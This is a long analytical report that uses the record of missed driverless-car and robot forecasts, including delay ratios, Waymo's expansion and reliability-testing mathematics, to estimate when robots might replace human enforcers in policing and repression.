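# Missed Forecasts for Driverless Cars and Robots, and What They Imply for Automated Policing and Repression

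## What is being forecast, and why past robot forecasts are consulted

Governments rely on police officers, soldiers and prison guards to watch, arrest and sometimes shoot people, and any of them can refuse. Several writers have argued that robots and artificial intelligence could one day take over this work, and that a government could then carry out repression that its human enforcers would have refused. Nobody knows how soon that might be possible. One argument that it will take a long time is that driverless cars, household robots and military ground robots mostly arrived later than forecast, if they arrived at all, so machines able to police a population will probably be late too.

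Arendt (1969) considered automated repression before most of the technology for it existed. In *Reflections on Violence*, she argued that no government had ever rested on violence alone, since even a totalitarian ruler needs a secret police and its informers. A state always has far better weapons than its citizens, but she thought this advantage lasted only while soldiers and police obeyed. Once they stop, the weapons can change hands within hours, as in the Hungarian Revolution. The one exception she allowed was robot soldiers, which would remove the human factor and might let one man with a pushbutton destroy whomever he pleased.

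Arendt's essay also contains an early missed forecast of this technology. Among the things "we know", she listed the engineer M. W. Thring's 1968 prediction that robot soldiers would make human soldiers "completely obsolete" within "a very few years", but 58 years later armies still consist of people.

The law professor Matthew Tokson gives a more recent version in *The Authoritarian Risks of AI Surveillance* (2025). He points to South Korea in 2024, when President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Staff and legislators barricaded the doors, and the soldiers did not fire on them. One soldier pointed his rifle at an opposition spokeswoman who had grabbed it, and backed down when she asked whether he was ashamed of himself. Tokson worries that a machine would have carried out the order. At the extreme, he thinks, one person commanding an automated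 force could dominate an area without human allies.

### Roff's argument about who has to be paid

Heather Roff, who writes on autonomous weapons, framed the claim in terms of what a ruler owes his supporters. In a March 2016 post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, she began from the work of Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues on political survival. On their account, a leader stays in office by using money, status or other goods to satisfy a "winning coalition", the people whose support keeps him there. A ruler who relies on violence must also satisfy the people who carry it out, because he cannot do without them.

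Now suppose he can buy weapons that choose and attack targets without a human operator, and can link them to systems that track people's movements, faces and online activity. He does not have to pay these weapons, and they cannot oppose his policies. The rest of the coalition also loses leverage, because he can frighten its members with the same machines instead of buying their support. Roff expected that once leading militaries had such weapons, states unable to develop their own would buy them, openly or on the black market.

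Roff herself raised the objection that leaders need bureaucracies and political institutions, and that the people in them want something in return for their support. She accepted that this was true of every regime so far. But those regimes also had to terrorise their populations through human beings, who are corruptible and fickle, so she argued that we cannot tell from their record what would happen under a regime that did not need human beings for this. She also considered the objection that people eventually rise up against constant surveillance and terror, and answered only that they might or might not, depending on the regime, its money and its technology.

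Her reply shows that history does not rule out the possibility, but a ruler would still need people to build, program, charge and repair the machines. In the Hannah Arendt Center's *The Impact of Modern Warfare on Power and Politics* (2013), Roger Berkowitz granted that no tyrant is fully autonomous, but argued that programmers and electricians can justify their jobs to themselves far more easily than soldiers and secret agents who arrest and kill dissenters. That seems psychologically right, but each member of a small technical staff has more leverage than any one policeman, so a ruler might end up relying more heavily on each of a smaller number of people.

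A reader's comment under Roff's post described a nearer possibility, in which riot robots still need a great deal of remote human supervision. The operators could be fewer than the riot police they replace, they would face no danger, and their superiors could check every action in the digital record. A government could also gather them in a few buildings, where a handful of armed loyalists could control many unarmed operators. The regime would then need the loyalty of fewer people, even without robots that act on their own.

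The law professor Elizabeth Joh expects much the same of ordinary American policing. In *The Consequences of Automating and Deskilling the Police* (2019), she predicted "not the absence of humans, but many fewer of them". So there are two outcomes to forecast, a force with hardly any people and a force with far fewer than now, and the second could come much sooner.

### The work the machines would have to do

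Shooting is a small part of enforcement. Joh points out that most police work is patrol, that arrests are infrequent, and that only 27% of American officers say they have ever fired their weapon on duty. Several of the duller tasks look easy to automate. Roads and cars could issue traffic tickets automatically, and an American patent describes a self-driving police car that would take an arrested person to the station and scan for weapons on the way.

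Controlling unwilling people takes more than this. It breaks down into eight physical tasks, most of which resemble tasks that civilian or military robot builders have already tried to automate.

| Task | What the machine has to do | Nearest problem in the record of robots |
|---|---|---|
| Watch | Observe streets, buildings and gatherings | Fixed cameras, drones, security patrols |
| Identify | Match a face, a walk, a car or a phone to a name | Recognition software, which needs no body |
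| Warn | Give an order that people hear and understand | Loudspeakers |
| Block | Reach a door, road or bridge in time and hold it | Driverless cars on open roads |
| Disperse | Move into a crowd and make it leave | Driving among pedestrians, who here may resist |
| Search | Enter a home, climb stairs, open drawers, bags and clothing | Household robots |
| Detain | Hold a struggling person without killing them | Almost nothing comparable |
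| Use force | Strike or shoot the intended person | Armed drones and military ground robots |

The upper rows of the table need sensors, software and a loudspeaker. Blocking and dispersing need a machine that can travel through crowded places. Searching and detaining need manipulation, which means grasping, moving and using objects, applied here to a frightened person. A government that automated only the upper rows would know a great deal about its opponents but would still have to send people to detain them. Today's police robots are mostly at that stage. Tokson describes some in China that follow a wanted person until officers arrive, though others can knock a suspect over or fire a net.

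### Levels of automation and the operating domain

"Autonomous" is a vague term, so engineers who work on driverless vehicles use the six levels defined in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from SAE International, an association of vehicle engineers. The levels differ in how they divide the driving between a person and a system. At Level 0 the person does all of it. At Level 1 the system either steers or controls the speed, and at Level 2 it does both while the driver supervises. A Level 3 system does all the driving but may call on a person to take over. A Level 4 system needs no such person, because it can bring the vehicle to a safe stop by itself when something goes wrong, but it works only under limited conditions. A Level 5 system can drive wherever a typically skilled human could.

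Those limited conditions are the operating domain (SAE's term is "operational design domain"), meaning the places, speeds, weather and other circumstances in which a machine can work without a human driver. One of SAE's examples is a vehicle that runs only inside a particular military base, in daylight, at up to 25 miles per hour.

The domain, meaning the conditions a vehicle operates in, often matters more than its level of automation. Airport shuttles and people movers that follow a fixed course behind physical barriers have operated at Level 4 for many decades. SAE International considers even a Level 3 system a greater technical challenge on an open road with mixed traffic and bad weather. A forecast that driverless vehicles will arrive by a certain year therefore means little unless the forecaster names the domain. Robot guards would likewise need separate forecasts for a prison corridor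 and a crowded old town.

SAE's levels fit coercion badly in one respect, because they don't count remote driving, in which a distant person directly controls the machine's movements, as automation. A riot robot steered by a policeman in another city would fall outside the scale, but it could still give a ruler what the commenter on Roff's post had in mind.

### Forecasting from similar past cases

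Research on planning gives a reason to consult the record of driverless cars instead of only studying police robots directly. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) describes a strong tendency to treat each problem as unique and to neglect the statistics of the past. People take an "inside view", forecasting from their own plans and from scenarios of how the work will go, and the forecast comes out too optimistic. The remedy is the "outside view", forecasting from the record of similar cases instead of from the details of the case at hand.

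*From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) retells the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's favourite illustration, a forecasting failure by a team he belonged to. The team was writing a new school curriculum in Israel, and its members' written estimates of the time they needed ranged from 18 to 30 months. Somebody then asked the team's curriculum expert how comparable teams had fared. He recalled that about 40% had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later.

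A delay ratio measures such a miss by dividing the time a thing actually took by the time its forecast allowed, both counted from the date of the forecast. For the curriculum, the ratio is between 3.2 (96 months against 30) and 5.3 (96 against 18). The 40% of teams that gave up have no ratio, and a study that counted only finished projects would miss them. Robots that have not arrived present the same problem. If Thring's "very few years" meant five, the ratio for his forecast is already more than 11 and still rising.

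In McKinsey Quarterly, Kahneman called the near-perfect forecast in his own case "surely a fluke." He based his argument instead on the general claim that the outside view, with a properly chosen reference class, gives the forecaster a rough idea of where the answer lies. A reference class is a set of past cases similar enough to the new one that their outcomes can be used to forecast it.

Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish scholar of large projects, turned this into a procedure. The forecaster picks a class of similar finished projects, works out how their results were distributed, and places the new project in that distribution, without having to predict what in particular will go wrong. Planners traditionally add a fixed contingency to a cost estimate, often 10%, according to the UK government's *Updating the evidence behind the optimism bias uplifts for transport appraisals*. But only 40% of the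 172 finished road projects Flyvbjerg used had stayed within 10% of their estimates. For a motorway estimated at £100 million, planners would need a budget of £115 million to have an even chance of keeping to it, and £132 million for a four-in-five chance.

### Which past cases count

The forecast depends on the choice of reference class. Flyvbjerg wants a class broad enough for meaningful statistics but narrow enough for a true comparison, and these aims conflict. Even a small decision about how to classify a project can change the forecast considerably. Flyvbjerg puts guided buses that run on wheels under roads, and guided buses that run on tracks under rail. For an even chance of staying within budget, a scheme estimated at £100 million needs £115 million if it runs on wheels and £140 million if it runs on tracks.

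In *Reference class forecasting*, Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues find that questions remain about the method's validity, applicability and limits, even for the large construction projects on which it has been used most. Flyvbjerg concedes that new technology makes the method harder to apply because precedents are hard to find. There are perhaps a dozen finished robot programmes to draw on, and they are of very different kinds. A forecaster who compares a robot policeman with a driverless taxi will get a later date than one who compares it with a surveillance camera or an armed drone, so people can choose a comparison that supports the timeline they already expect.

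It also matters who made the old forecasts. Flyvbjerg blames inaccurate estimates on honest optimism and on what he calls strategic misrepresentation, in which promoters skew their estimates to win approval and funding. A company raising money for driverless cars has good reason to name an early date. A scholar who warns about robot police does not have that incentive, though she may have other reasons to make the danger sound close. If salesmanship accounts for much of the delay ratio for company announcements, applying that ratio to her forecast would make the predicted date too late.

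The record is still useful, because a baseline is only where the forecast starts. In Kahneman's example, someone guessing a woman's height starts with the average for women in her city, then revises the guess on learning that her son plays centre for his school basketball team. Flyvbjerg would let planners use a smaller uplift than their class implies only if they had evidence that they were better at estimating than their predecessors. Anyone who thinks a dictatorship would get its robots sooner than a taxi company did should have to meet a similar standard.

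Applying the method to machines for repression raises three questions: how late earlier robots were relative to dated forecasts, what delayed them, and whether the same causes would delay a state that wants machines to replace human enforcers. The answer to the third question can differ by cause. Fear of lawsuits after a crash may slow a taxi company but not a dictator, while a robot hand that cannot open a locked drawer is as useless to a dictator as to anyone else.

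## Driverless car forecasts and what happened

People who argue that robots always come late usually have driverless cars in mind, because so many company heads predicted when they would arrive. The promises go back to 1956, when General Motors showed a film at Motorama, its travelling car show, about a family in 1976 whose car drives itself along an automated highway.

The table lists that promise and ten later ones. Several concern robotaxis, which are hired cars with no human driver. The last column gives the delay ratio, which is the actual time divided by the forecast time. A forecast for 2021 is due on the last day of that year. If the promised technology has not arrived, the actual time is measured to December 2026, so the final ratio will be higher if the technology ever arrives.

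| Who, when and where | Promise | Outcome | Delay ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Motors, 1956, Motorama film | A family in 1976 rides along an automated highway | The United States has no such highway | More than 3.3 |
| Sergey Brin of Google, September 2012, at the signing of California's driverless car law | Ordinary people can ride within five years | Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened driverless rides to the public in the Phoenix area in October 2020 | 1.6 |
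| Wang Jin of Baidu, 2015 | Baidu sells driverless cars to Chinese consumers by 2020 | It did not | More than 2 |
| BMW, July 2016, announcement with Intel and Mobileye | Fully automated driving in a production car by 2021 | The model it named went on sale in 2021 as the iX and needed an attentive driver | More than 1.8 |
| Ford, August 2016, press release | A robotaxi without steering wheel or pedals in service in 2021 | Argo AI, the company developing the system for Ford, shut down in 2022 | None (abandoned) |
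| John Zimmer, president of Lyft, September 2016, essay on Medium | Most Lyft rides are in driverless cars within five years | Human drivers still provide most of them | More than 2 |
| McKinsey, 2017, report | Level 4 vehicles probably appear within five years, limited to particular areas | Phoenix, 2020 | 0.6 to 0.8 |
| Honda, 2017 | A Level 3 car on the market by 2020 | March 2021 | 1.1 |
| Waymo, March 2018, announcement with Jaguar | Up to 20,000 electric Jaguars in the first two years of production, starting in 2020 | Waymo had 4,000 cars in October 2026 | More than 1.8 |
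| Elon Musk of Tesla, April 2019, investor event | Over a million robotaxis on the road in 2020 | Tesla was still testing in a few cities in 2026 | More than 4 |
| Waymo, November 2025, company blog | Riders in five new cities during 2026 | All five had riders by 24 February 2026 | About 0.2 |

Seven of the eleven things forecast have not arrived. Apart from Waymo's promise of 2025, the two forecasts from 2017 did best, and both made limited claims. Honda promised only a Level 3 car, which may still need a person to take over, and it leased out only about 100 of them in Japan. McKinsey wrote that proving such vehicles safe might take years, because engineers would have to expose them to many uncommon situations. Precise forecasts could still fail. Ford named a level of automation, a use and a year, but it gave up.

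### Vague promises and famous failures

A 2021 Gizmodo retrospective includes the Baidu, Lyft, Honda and McKinsey forecasts, along with a 2016 Business Insider forecast of 10 million self-driving cars on the road by 2020. Business Insider added that not all would be fully autonomous, so whether its forecast came true depends on how much of the driving a car must do to count as self-driving.

Brin's forecast has a similar problem. In 2020, Waymo's public service covered only some suburbs of Phoenix, and it did not reach the city centre until 2022. Using the later date raises the ratio from 1.6 to 2. The General Motors film is vaguer still, since it was an advertisement and may not have been a forecast at all.

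The meaning of "self-driving car" has also shifted. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, has scored driverless car forecasts every year since 2018. Brooks (2026) recalls in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* that the term used to mean a family car that needed nothing from a person except a destination. It now means a taxi service whose cars can get help from people in a control room. People who agree on these facts can therefore disagree about whether the promise of 2012 came true.

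Brooks also keeps a chart of 20 forecasts that major executives had made by 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and by his count none came true on time or has come true since. The chart covers famous promises by executives, so it is not a random sample. Gizmodo's writer was also looking for embarrassing forecasts, and mentioned Honda as the exception.

Forecasts that come true get less attention. Waymo promised service in Austin and Atlanta for 2025 and opened in both. Waymo's *Introducing our next city* (2025), posted that July, promised Dallas for 2026, and its *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025), posted four months later, added Miami, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando for the same year. Waymo met all these dates with months to spare. Even if the 2026 promises meant service that anyone could use without an invitation, Waymo met the last of them, in San Antonio, on 14 October 2026.

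These promises were much easier to keep than Ford's, because Waymo already had cars carrying passengers without drivers in several cities and was saying when it would do the same in another. Brin, Ford and Musk were giving dates for something nobody had yet built. A low ratio for copying a working service is weak evidence of how long a first police robot would take, but it suggests that once one city had such robots, others could get them quickly.

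Counting only finished cases can also make the record look too good. The four finished cases in the table have an average ratio of about 0.9, as though driverless cars had come slightly early, but that average leaves out the seven developments that have not arrived.

### Ten cities by July 2023

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had no product to sell, so his forecast is a cleaner test. In early 2016 he bet at even odds that self-driving ride services would be available in ten American cities by July 2023. So many people disagreed with him that he made about a dozen similar bets. He put the probability at 60% in April 2016 and below 50% by 2018. He conceded in July 2023, when only Phoenix clearly qualified, although a generous count could have added cities where Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, was running or preparing a service, often with waiting lists. Cruise suspended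 operations later that year, and General Motors closed it in December 2024.

When he conceded, Christiano gave a new median forecast of about 2.5 years, or around January 2026, for when the public could hail a driverless car in ten of the 50 largest American cities. He thought the actual date was equally likely to fall before or after that. He had first written two years but changed it within a minute.

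The tenth city opened in 2026, but the month depends on whether Orlando counts and whether service limited to invited riders counts. The Associated Press (2026) reported on 24 February that Waymo was expanding to ten metropolitan markets, including Orlando. Orlando is not among the 50 largest cities, so under Christiano's stricter version the tenth was Nashville. *Waymo Starts Autonomous Ride-Hailing Service in Nashville* (Panzer, 2026) reports that riders started there on 7 April. At that stage, only people Waymo invited could ride in several of these cities. Waymo's *From the road* (2026) announced that Houston opened to everyone on 20 August, which brought the number of cities open without an invitation to ten. Without Orlando, the tenth came on 14 October, when Waymo opened San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa.

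| What counts as the tenth city | Date in 2026 | Ratio for the 2016 bet (87 months allowed) | Ratio for the 2023 median (30 months allowed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any metropolitan area, invited riders | 24 February | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| One of the 50 largest cities, invited riders | 7 April | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| Any metropolitan area, open to anyone | 20 August | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| One of the 50 largest cities, open to anyone | 14 October | 1.4 | 1.3 |

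The 2016 bet comes out at 1.4 on every reading, counted from April 2016. The 2023 forecast was one to nine months early. A median should be too early about half the time, so that is a good result, especially from someone who said he knew nothing about the field beyond public announcements. He also said he would take even odds on July 2028, and he would have won that bet with more than a year and a half to spare.

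One of his forecasts is still open. Some of the original bets required the service to cover more than half of the commutes in each city, allowing for bad weather, and he gave a median of 3.5 years for that version, or about January 2027. That coverage will probably come later. In Nashville and Miami, for example, Waymo started with 60 square miles each. It has been adding territory since, and *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) describes an October expansion that included Nashville.

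### Rodney Brooks's scorecards

Brooks made his predictions on 1 January 2018, when many people thought them very pessimistic. Most take the form "no earlier than" a given year. The table below shows the main ones about driverless cars. It gives Brooks's own scores first, then the scores a passenger might give if they ignored whether somebody in a control room sometimes helps.

| Prediction | No earlier than | Brooks's view | A passenger's view |
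|---|---|---|---|
| A driverless taxi service in a major city, with fixed pick-up points and limits on weather and hours | 2021 | Right, because humans still intervene | Close: the Phoenix suburbs opened in October 2020, the city centre in 2022 |
| Freeway lanes where driverless cars communicate and drive closer together and faster than people may | 2024 | Right | Right |
| Driverless taxis in ten major cities, using cars that people drive at other times | 2025 | Right | Right: the tenth city came in 2026, and with taxis that do no other work |
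| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 largest cities | 2028 | Right, scored early | Almost certainly right |
| A driverless taxi that picks up and drops off anywhere within its area | 2032 | Looks fulfilled in San Francisco, but humans help | Wrong by about eight years |
| A city bans human-driven cars and parking from a sizeable area | 2027 (and by 2031) | Right on 2027, "in grave danger" on 2031 | The same |

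The prediction for 2032 matters most here. Brooks wrote that Waymo offered something that looks and feels like this service in San Francisco eight years earlier than he had predicted. He does not count his prediction as a miss, because the cars have human helpers and will stop in fewer places than a human driver would. The two dozen rides he took in 2025 rarely ended right at his own door.

His rule is defensible, since companies did promise cars that needed nobody. It also protects him from his one clear error of pessimism, which was to overestimate how often the cars now receive remote assistance. In remote assistance, a distant person answers the car's questions or suggests a course while the car keeps control. In January he wrote that this was thought to happen every few miles. Hubbard (2026) analysed state data in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*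 and found 161,824 remote assistance stops in 33.3 million miles from July to September, or one in about 200 miles. That figure may leave out help that the cars received without stopping.

In August 2026 Brooks relaxed his definition for the prediction about 50 cities to accept services with remote helpers, but not ones with a safety driver in a front seat. He explains in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that he scored it early because he could not see Waymo going from about ten cities in 2026 to 50 in 2027. His conclusion still looks safe, since Waymo had reached 15 cities by October and would need to more than triple that, and its plans in February were for 20 or more.

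"No earlier than" predictions are easy to get right. Someone who predicted "no earlier than 2100" for everything would have a perfect score today. Such forecasts also have no delay ratio, because they don't include a date by which something will happen. Brooks did give a deadline when he predicted a ban on human drivers by 2031, and he was probably too optimistic, like everybody else. He says the same about his predictions overall.

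### Who was wrong

Company heads made the worst forecasts, and Musk kept missing even when he was forecasting only a few months ahead. In October 2025 he said that Tesla's robotaxi service in Austin, which had started with about 30 cars, would have 500 by the end of the year. By November the plan was to double the fleet to about 60, and Brooks found no evidence that Tesla had done even that. Musk also wanted the service to be in six more cities by the end of 2025, but according to Brooks it reached none.

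Some journalists repeated the optimism and then overcorrected. Business Insider forecast in 2016 that cars would be able to handle every situation on the road by 2019, but in 2020 it suggested that total autonomy could be decades away. Gizmodo was not confident in 2021 that it would arrive by 2030. Both meant cars that can drive anywhere, which still do not exist, so neither of these later forecasts has been wrong so far. But their readers would hardly have guessed that Waymo would be selling driverless rides in 15 cities by 2026.

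It is harder to say that investors were wrong. Christiano argues that a high valuation can make sense even at a modest probability of success, because the prize is so large. General Motors' investment in Cruise failed, but Waymo's backers don't look foolish. At the end of 2025, Waymo was considering a stock market listing at around $100 billion, on annual revenue of about $350 million.

Engineers seem to have been right to be skeptical. Christiano recalls that people he talked to in technology companies, universities and the car industry mostly thought even odds were too high, and that the three who worked on driverless cars thought them crazy. This evidence is one man's memory of conversations, and it includes only three insiders. The missed deadline also doesn't show whether 30% or 1% was the better estimate, though 1% looks too low because the tenth city came less than three years later.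 In hindsight, Christiano thinks he should have said 30 to 40%, and that 10% would have been about as unreasonable as his 60%.

The published record overstates how optimistic the field was, because most of the people who announced dates were raising money. If a scholar or a military engineer gives a date for robot police, the ratio of 1.4 from Christiano's bet is probably a better guide than Musk's ratios above 4. But the 1.4 is weak evidence, because it comes from one bet by an outsider who had spent 10 to 20 hours on the subject.

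### Robotaxis in late 2026

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, now dominates the American driverless car business. DiMauro's *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (2026) reports that it had 4,000 cars in October 2026 and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027. Reuters' *Waymo plans to quintuple fleet to 20,000, Semafor reports* (2026) also reports a target of 8,000 by the end of 2026, a $5 billion loan, and plans for London, Tokyo, Singapore and Canada. To reach 8,000, Waymo would have had to double its fleet in ten weeks.

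California publishes the best data on how much people use the service. Waymo gave 1,528,823 driverless rides there in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week, 50% more than a year earlier. But rides fell 3% from the second quarter to the third, probably in part because Waymo stopped using freeways in May after several safety incidents and only returned to them at the end of July. The cars drove with nobody aboard for 47.9% of their miles in the third quarter, up from 41.1%. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, or that Waymo was preparing to serve new areas.

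In Waymo's *Ready to Ride* (2026), published in February, co-chief executive Tekedra Mawakana said the company was on track to give more than a million rides a week nationwide by the end of the year, up from over 400,000 at the time. In September it gave 357,000 a week in California, so it would need about 640,000 a week from other states, where it opened in most of its cities only this year. Waymo has kept all its promises about cities, but it will almost certainly miss this target.

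Its two American rivals are far behind. Amazon's Zoox runs vehicles without steering wheels in parts of Las Vegas and San Francisco. In August Brooks wrote that it had expanded in San Francisco but was still not really available to the public. He says Tesla's driverless taxis all have a human driver inside or one following in a chase car. Brooks has criticised Musk's forecasts for years, but the Associated Press also described Zoox and Tesla in February as still testing in only a few cities. Chinese companies run large fleets as well.

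Musk promised a million robotaxis for 2020. Waymo has 4,000, which is 0.4% of that number. Waymo plans to have 20,000, the same number it announced with Jaguar in 2018. If it has that many at the end of 2027, the delay ratio for the 2018 promise will be about 2.

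## Why rare situations delayed driverless cars

Companies gave convincing demonstrations of driverless cars long before any of them could sell rides. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, described one to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 (*Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*). Around 2014, a friend who worked on Google's cars took him for a drive around Palo Alto. The drive went perfectly, and Karpathy thought the technology was very close. The public could not ride without a driver until 2020, and then only in some suburbs of Phoenix.

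One perfect ride is weak evidence that a driverless car is reliable, because even a fairly bad car completes most rides without a failure. If a car fails on one ride in 100, a visitor who takes ten rides has about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong. A company that gave 50,000 rides a day in such cars would have about 500 failures a day.

### How the remaining situations get rarer

In its first weeks of testing, a driverless car encounters traffic lights, parked cars and lane markings many times a day, so engineers soon have plenty of examples. Once the car handles these, most of its failures occur in the long tail, the many kinds of situation that are each rare but together come up often.

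Suppose a city has 1,000 kinds of odd situation, such as a mattress in the road or a police officer waving cars through a red light, and each kind occurs on average once every million miles. A car would then meet one of them every 1,000 miles. Suppose also, optimistically, that engineers can permanently fix how the cars handle a kind of situation after a car first meets it.

After 100,000 test miles, the cars have met about 95 of the 1,000 kinds of rare situation, so they meet new kinds only about a tenth less often than at the start. After 2.3 million miles, they have met 90% of the kinds and meet a new one once every 10,000 miles. After another 2.3 million miles, they meet a new one once every 100,000 miles.

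But some real situations are rarer than others. If there are another 1,000 kinds that each come up once in ten million miles, the cars will have met only about a third of them after the same 4.6 million miles, and a surprise will come about once every 14,000 miles instead of every 100,000. Nearly all the remaining surprises will be of this rarer sort, so each further tenfold reduction in surprises will take 23 million miles.

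Karpathy calls this "a march of nines". A demonstration that works 90% of the time has one nine, 99% is two and 99.9% is three, and he thinks each added nine takes the same amount of work. He recalled that Tesla got through two or three nines in his five years there, or roughly one every two years. At that rate, a company whose demonstration works 90% of the time would take about ten years to add five more nines, even though the demonstration looks nearly finished. He expects such a large gap between demonstration and product only where failures have serious consequences, as they do on roads.

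This is a rough estimate, because Karpathy did not say whether the percentages refer to rides, miles or situations, and he was unsure how many nines Tesla had gained. His rule also seems to conflict with the example above, in which the rarer situations take ten times as many miles to find. Both can be right if miles get cheaper as fast as a company needs more of them, as happened at Waymo. Its published safety comparisons covered 7.1 million driverless miles in a 2024 paper, 56.7 million in a 2025 paper and 271.3 million in the latest version, and passengers now help pay for the driving. Developers whose robots cannot earn money until they are reliable don't have this advantage.

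### How many miles prove that a car is safe

Even a car that has become safe enough needs a long record to prove it. Suppose it has the same small probability p of a failure on every mile, and that what happens on one mile does not affect the next. The probability of driving n miles without a failure is then

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

To be 95% confident that a car fails less than p times per mile, a tester needs it to drive n miles without a failure, where a car with failure rate p would have at most a 5% chance of doing the same. This requires pn to be at least ln 20, which is almost exactly 3, so the tester needs about 3/p miles without a failure.

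Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, applied this to road deaths in 2016. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) restates their calculation. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so p is 0.0000000109 and the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need more than 12 years to drive that far.

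Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo (2026) put the total at just over 220 million at the end of March. At that rate of about 50 million miles a quarter, the company must have passed 275 million in July, ten years after Kalra and Paddock's paper.

But the 275 million miles must be free of deaths. Waymo does not publish deaths as a separate category because it considers its mileage too small for a meaningful comparison. With one death, the same method requires 435 million miles, and with two, 578 million. At 50 million miles a quarter, Waymo would reach 435 million in spring 2027. The target is also debatable, since the national death rate includes country roads and freeways, while Waymo has driven mostly on city streets.

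Machines that are allowed to fail more often need much less testing. Showing that a robot fails less than once in 1,000 miles takes only about 3,000 miles without a failure. Zhao and colleagues give vehicles that inspect offshore rigs as an example of such machines.

### Counting other evidence, and counting failures

The 3/p rule leaves out everything the tester knew before the road test. Engineers may have good reason to trust a car, for instance because it has a simple backup system that can bring it to a safe stop and can be checked by conventional methods. Bayesian methods can include this evidence, but they normally require prior probabilities for every possible failure rate, and when the data contain few or no failures, the result depends heavily on those guesses.

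Zhao and colleagues ask the tester for much less information. The tester states how confident they are that the car already meets an engineering goal, here a death rate 100 times lower than that of human drivers, and names the lowest rate that could be physically possible, here one death in 10¹⁵ miles. Many sets of prior probabilities fit those two statements. Zhao and colleagues call their method conservative because it uses the set that gives the least confidence in the car after the test.

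The table gives the miles needed for 95% confidence that a car is at least as safe as a human driver. Zhao and colleagues published the figures 275, 69 and 476 million. The others follow from the 3/p reasoning or from the Zhao formula.

| Tester's confidence beforehand that the car is 100 times safer than people | Miles needed with no death | Miles needed with one death |
|---|---|---|
| Not used (the 3/p method) | 275 million | 435 million |
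| 90% | 69 million | 1.6 billion |
| 50% | 273 million | 1.8 billion |
| 10% | 476 million | 2.0 billion |

If no deaths occur during testing, strong prior evidence that the cars are safe cuts the required test driving to a quarter. RAND's figure is almost the same as the amount required for someone who initially thought there was a 50% chance that the cars were safe.

One death wipes out this advantage. The confident tester believed that the car was extremely safe, possibly close to perfect, but a nearly perfect car would almost never kill anybody. The death is therefore strong evidence for the other possibility, that the car is worse than a human driver. Its strength depends on the lowest death rate the tester considers possible. If that rate is one death in 100 billion miles, the mileage required in the 90% row after a death is about 710 million instead of 1.6 billion.

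All these calculations assume that the car stays the same during the test. But companies often change their software, and a fatal crash would probably make them change it again. The earlier test miles would then come from an older version of the car.

### A model of how long it takes

In *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* (31 December 2024), Paul Perrone tries to use this kind of reasoning to predict dates. He runs a company that develops driverless vehicles, and he wrote the paper with help from AI tools. He expects cars that can drive anywhere to take up to several decades, and vehicles on fenced industrial sites or in specialised military uses to come much sooner.

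In the part of his model about computing power, he assumes that a car must plan around 60 moving objects at once, that the work doubles with each extra object, and that engineering shortcuts cut the total to a thousandth. The car would then need 10¹⁶ operations a second, a thousand times what he thinks a car's computer could do in 2024. If that capacity doubles every 2.5 years, closing the gap takes 25 years. The size of the cut from shortcuts is a guess, and if they were ten times as effective, the wait would fall by about eight years. Waymo was already carrying passengers without a driver when the paper came out, so the requirement can't apply to driving in limited areas.

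The other part concerns reliability. Perrone assumes that the failure rate falls along a fixed curve as test miles accumulate:

death rate per mile = α × s × (miles driven)^(−β)

Here α sets the initial failure rate, s is the number of deaths per fatal failure, and β is the speed of improvement. In the worked example, α is 0.01, s is 2 and β is between 0.3 and 0.5. Reaching one death per 100 million miles then takes at least four trillion miles of driving, more than all Americans drive in a year.

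Waymo's record can be used to test these values. With β at 0.5, the model predicts that its cars would have killed about 660 people in their first 271 million miles, but they were in about three crashes that killed or seriously injured anyone. Perrone offers the numbers only as an illustration, and a starting rate 100 times lower would reduce the predicted deaths to about seven. Still, the example shows how easily such a model can produce very long timelines. Zhao and colleagues were more careful with such curves. They fitted several to 51 months of data on how often Waymo's test drivers took over, checked each curve's past predictions against what happened, and corrected for the errors.

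### From one machine to a fleet

A failure rate that seems tiny to a passenger can still mean failures every day for the company. The expected number is

failures = machines × encounters per machine × failure rate per encounter

Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week in May 2026, according to the company statement in IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?* It had 3,791 cars able to drive without a person, so each car gave about 132 rides a week on average. The failure rates in this table are made up, and a failure means any ride on which the car does something it should not.

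| Failure rate | Failures a week with 3,791 cars | Failures a week with the 20,000 cars planned for the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 rides | 500 | 2,640 |
| 1 in 10,000 rides | 50 | 264 |
| 1 in 100,000 rides | 5 | 26 |
| 1 in a million rides | 0.5 | 2.6 |

If one ride in 10,000 failed, someone who rode every day for a year would have a 96% chance of never seeing a failure, while the company would have about seven a day. If the fleet grows fivefold, the failure rate must fall by four fifths to keep the weekly number of failures the same. Likewise, if 10,000 police robots each stopped 20 people a day and got one stop in 10,000 wrong, there would be 20 wrong stops every day.

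Hubbard reports that Waymo's cars had 201 collisions in California in the third quarter of 2026, down from 291 in the second, even though they drove 18% more miles. These counts include any contact, however slight. The rate fell to 6 collisions per million miles, the lowest of the seven quarters with comparable data.

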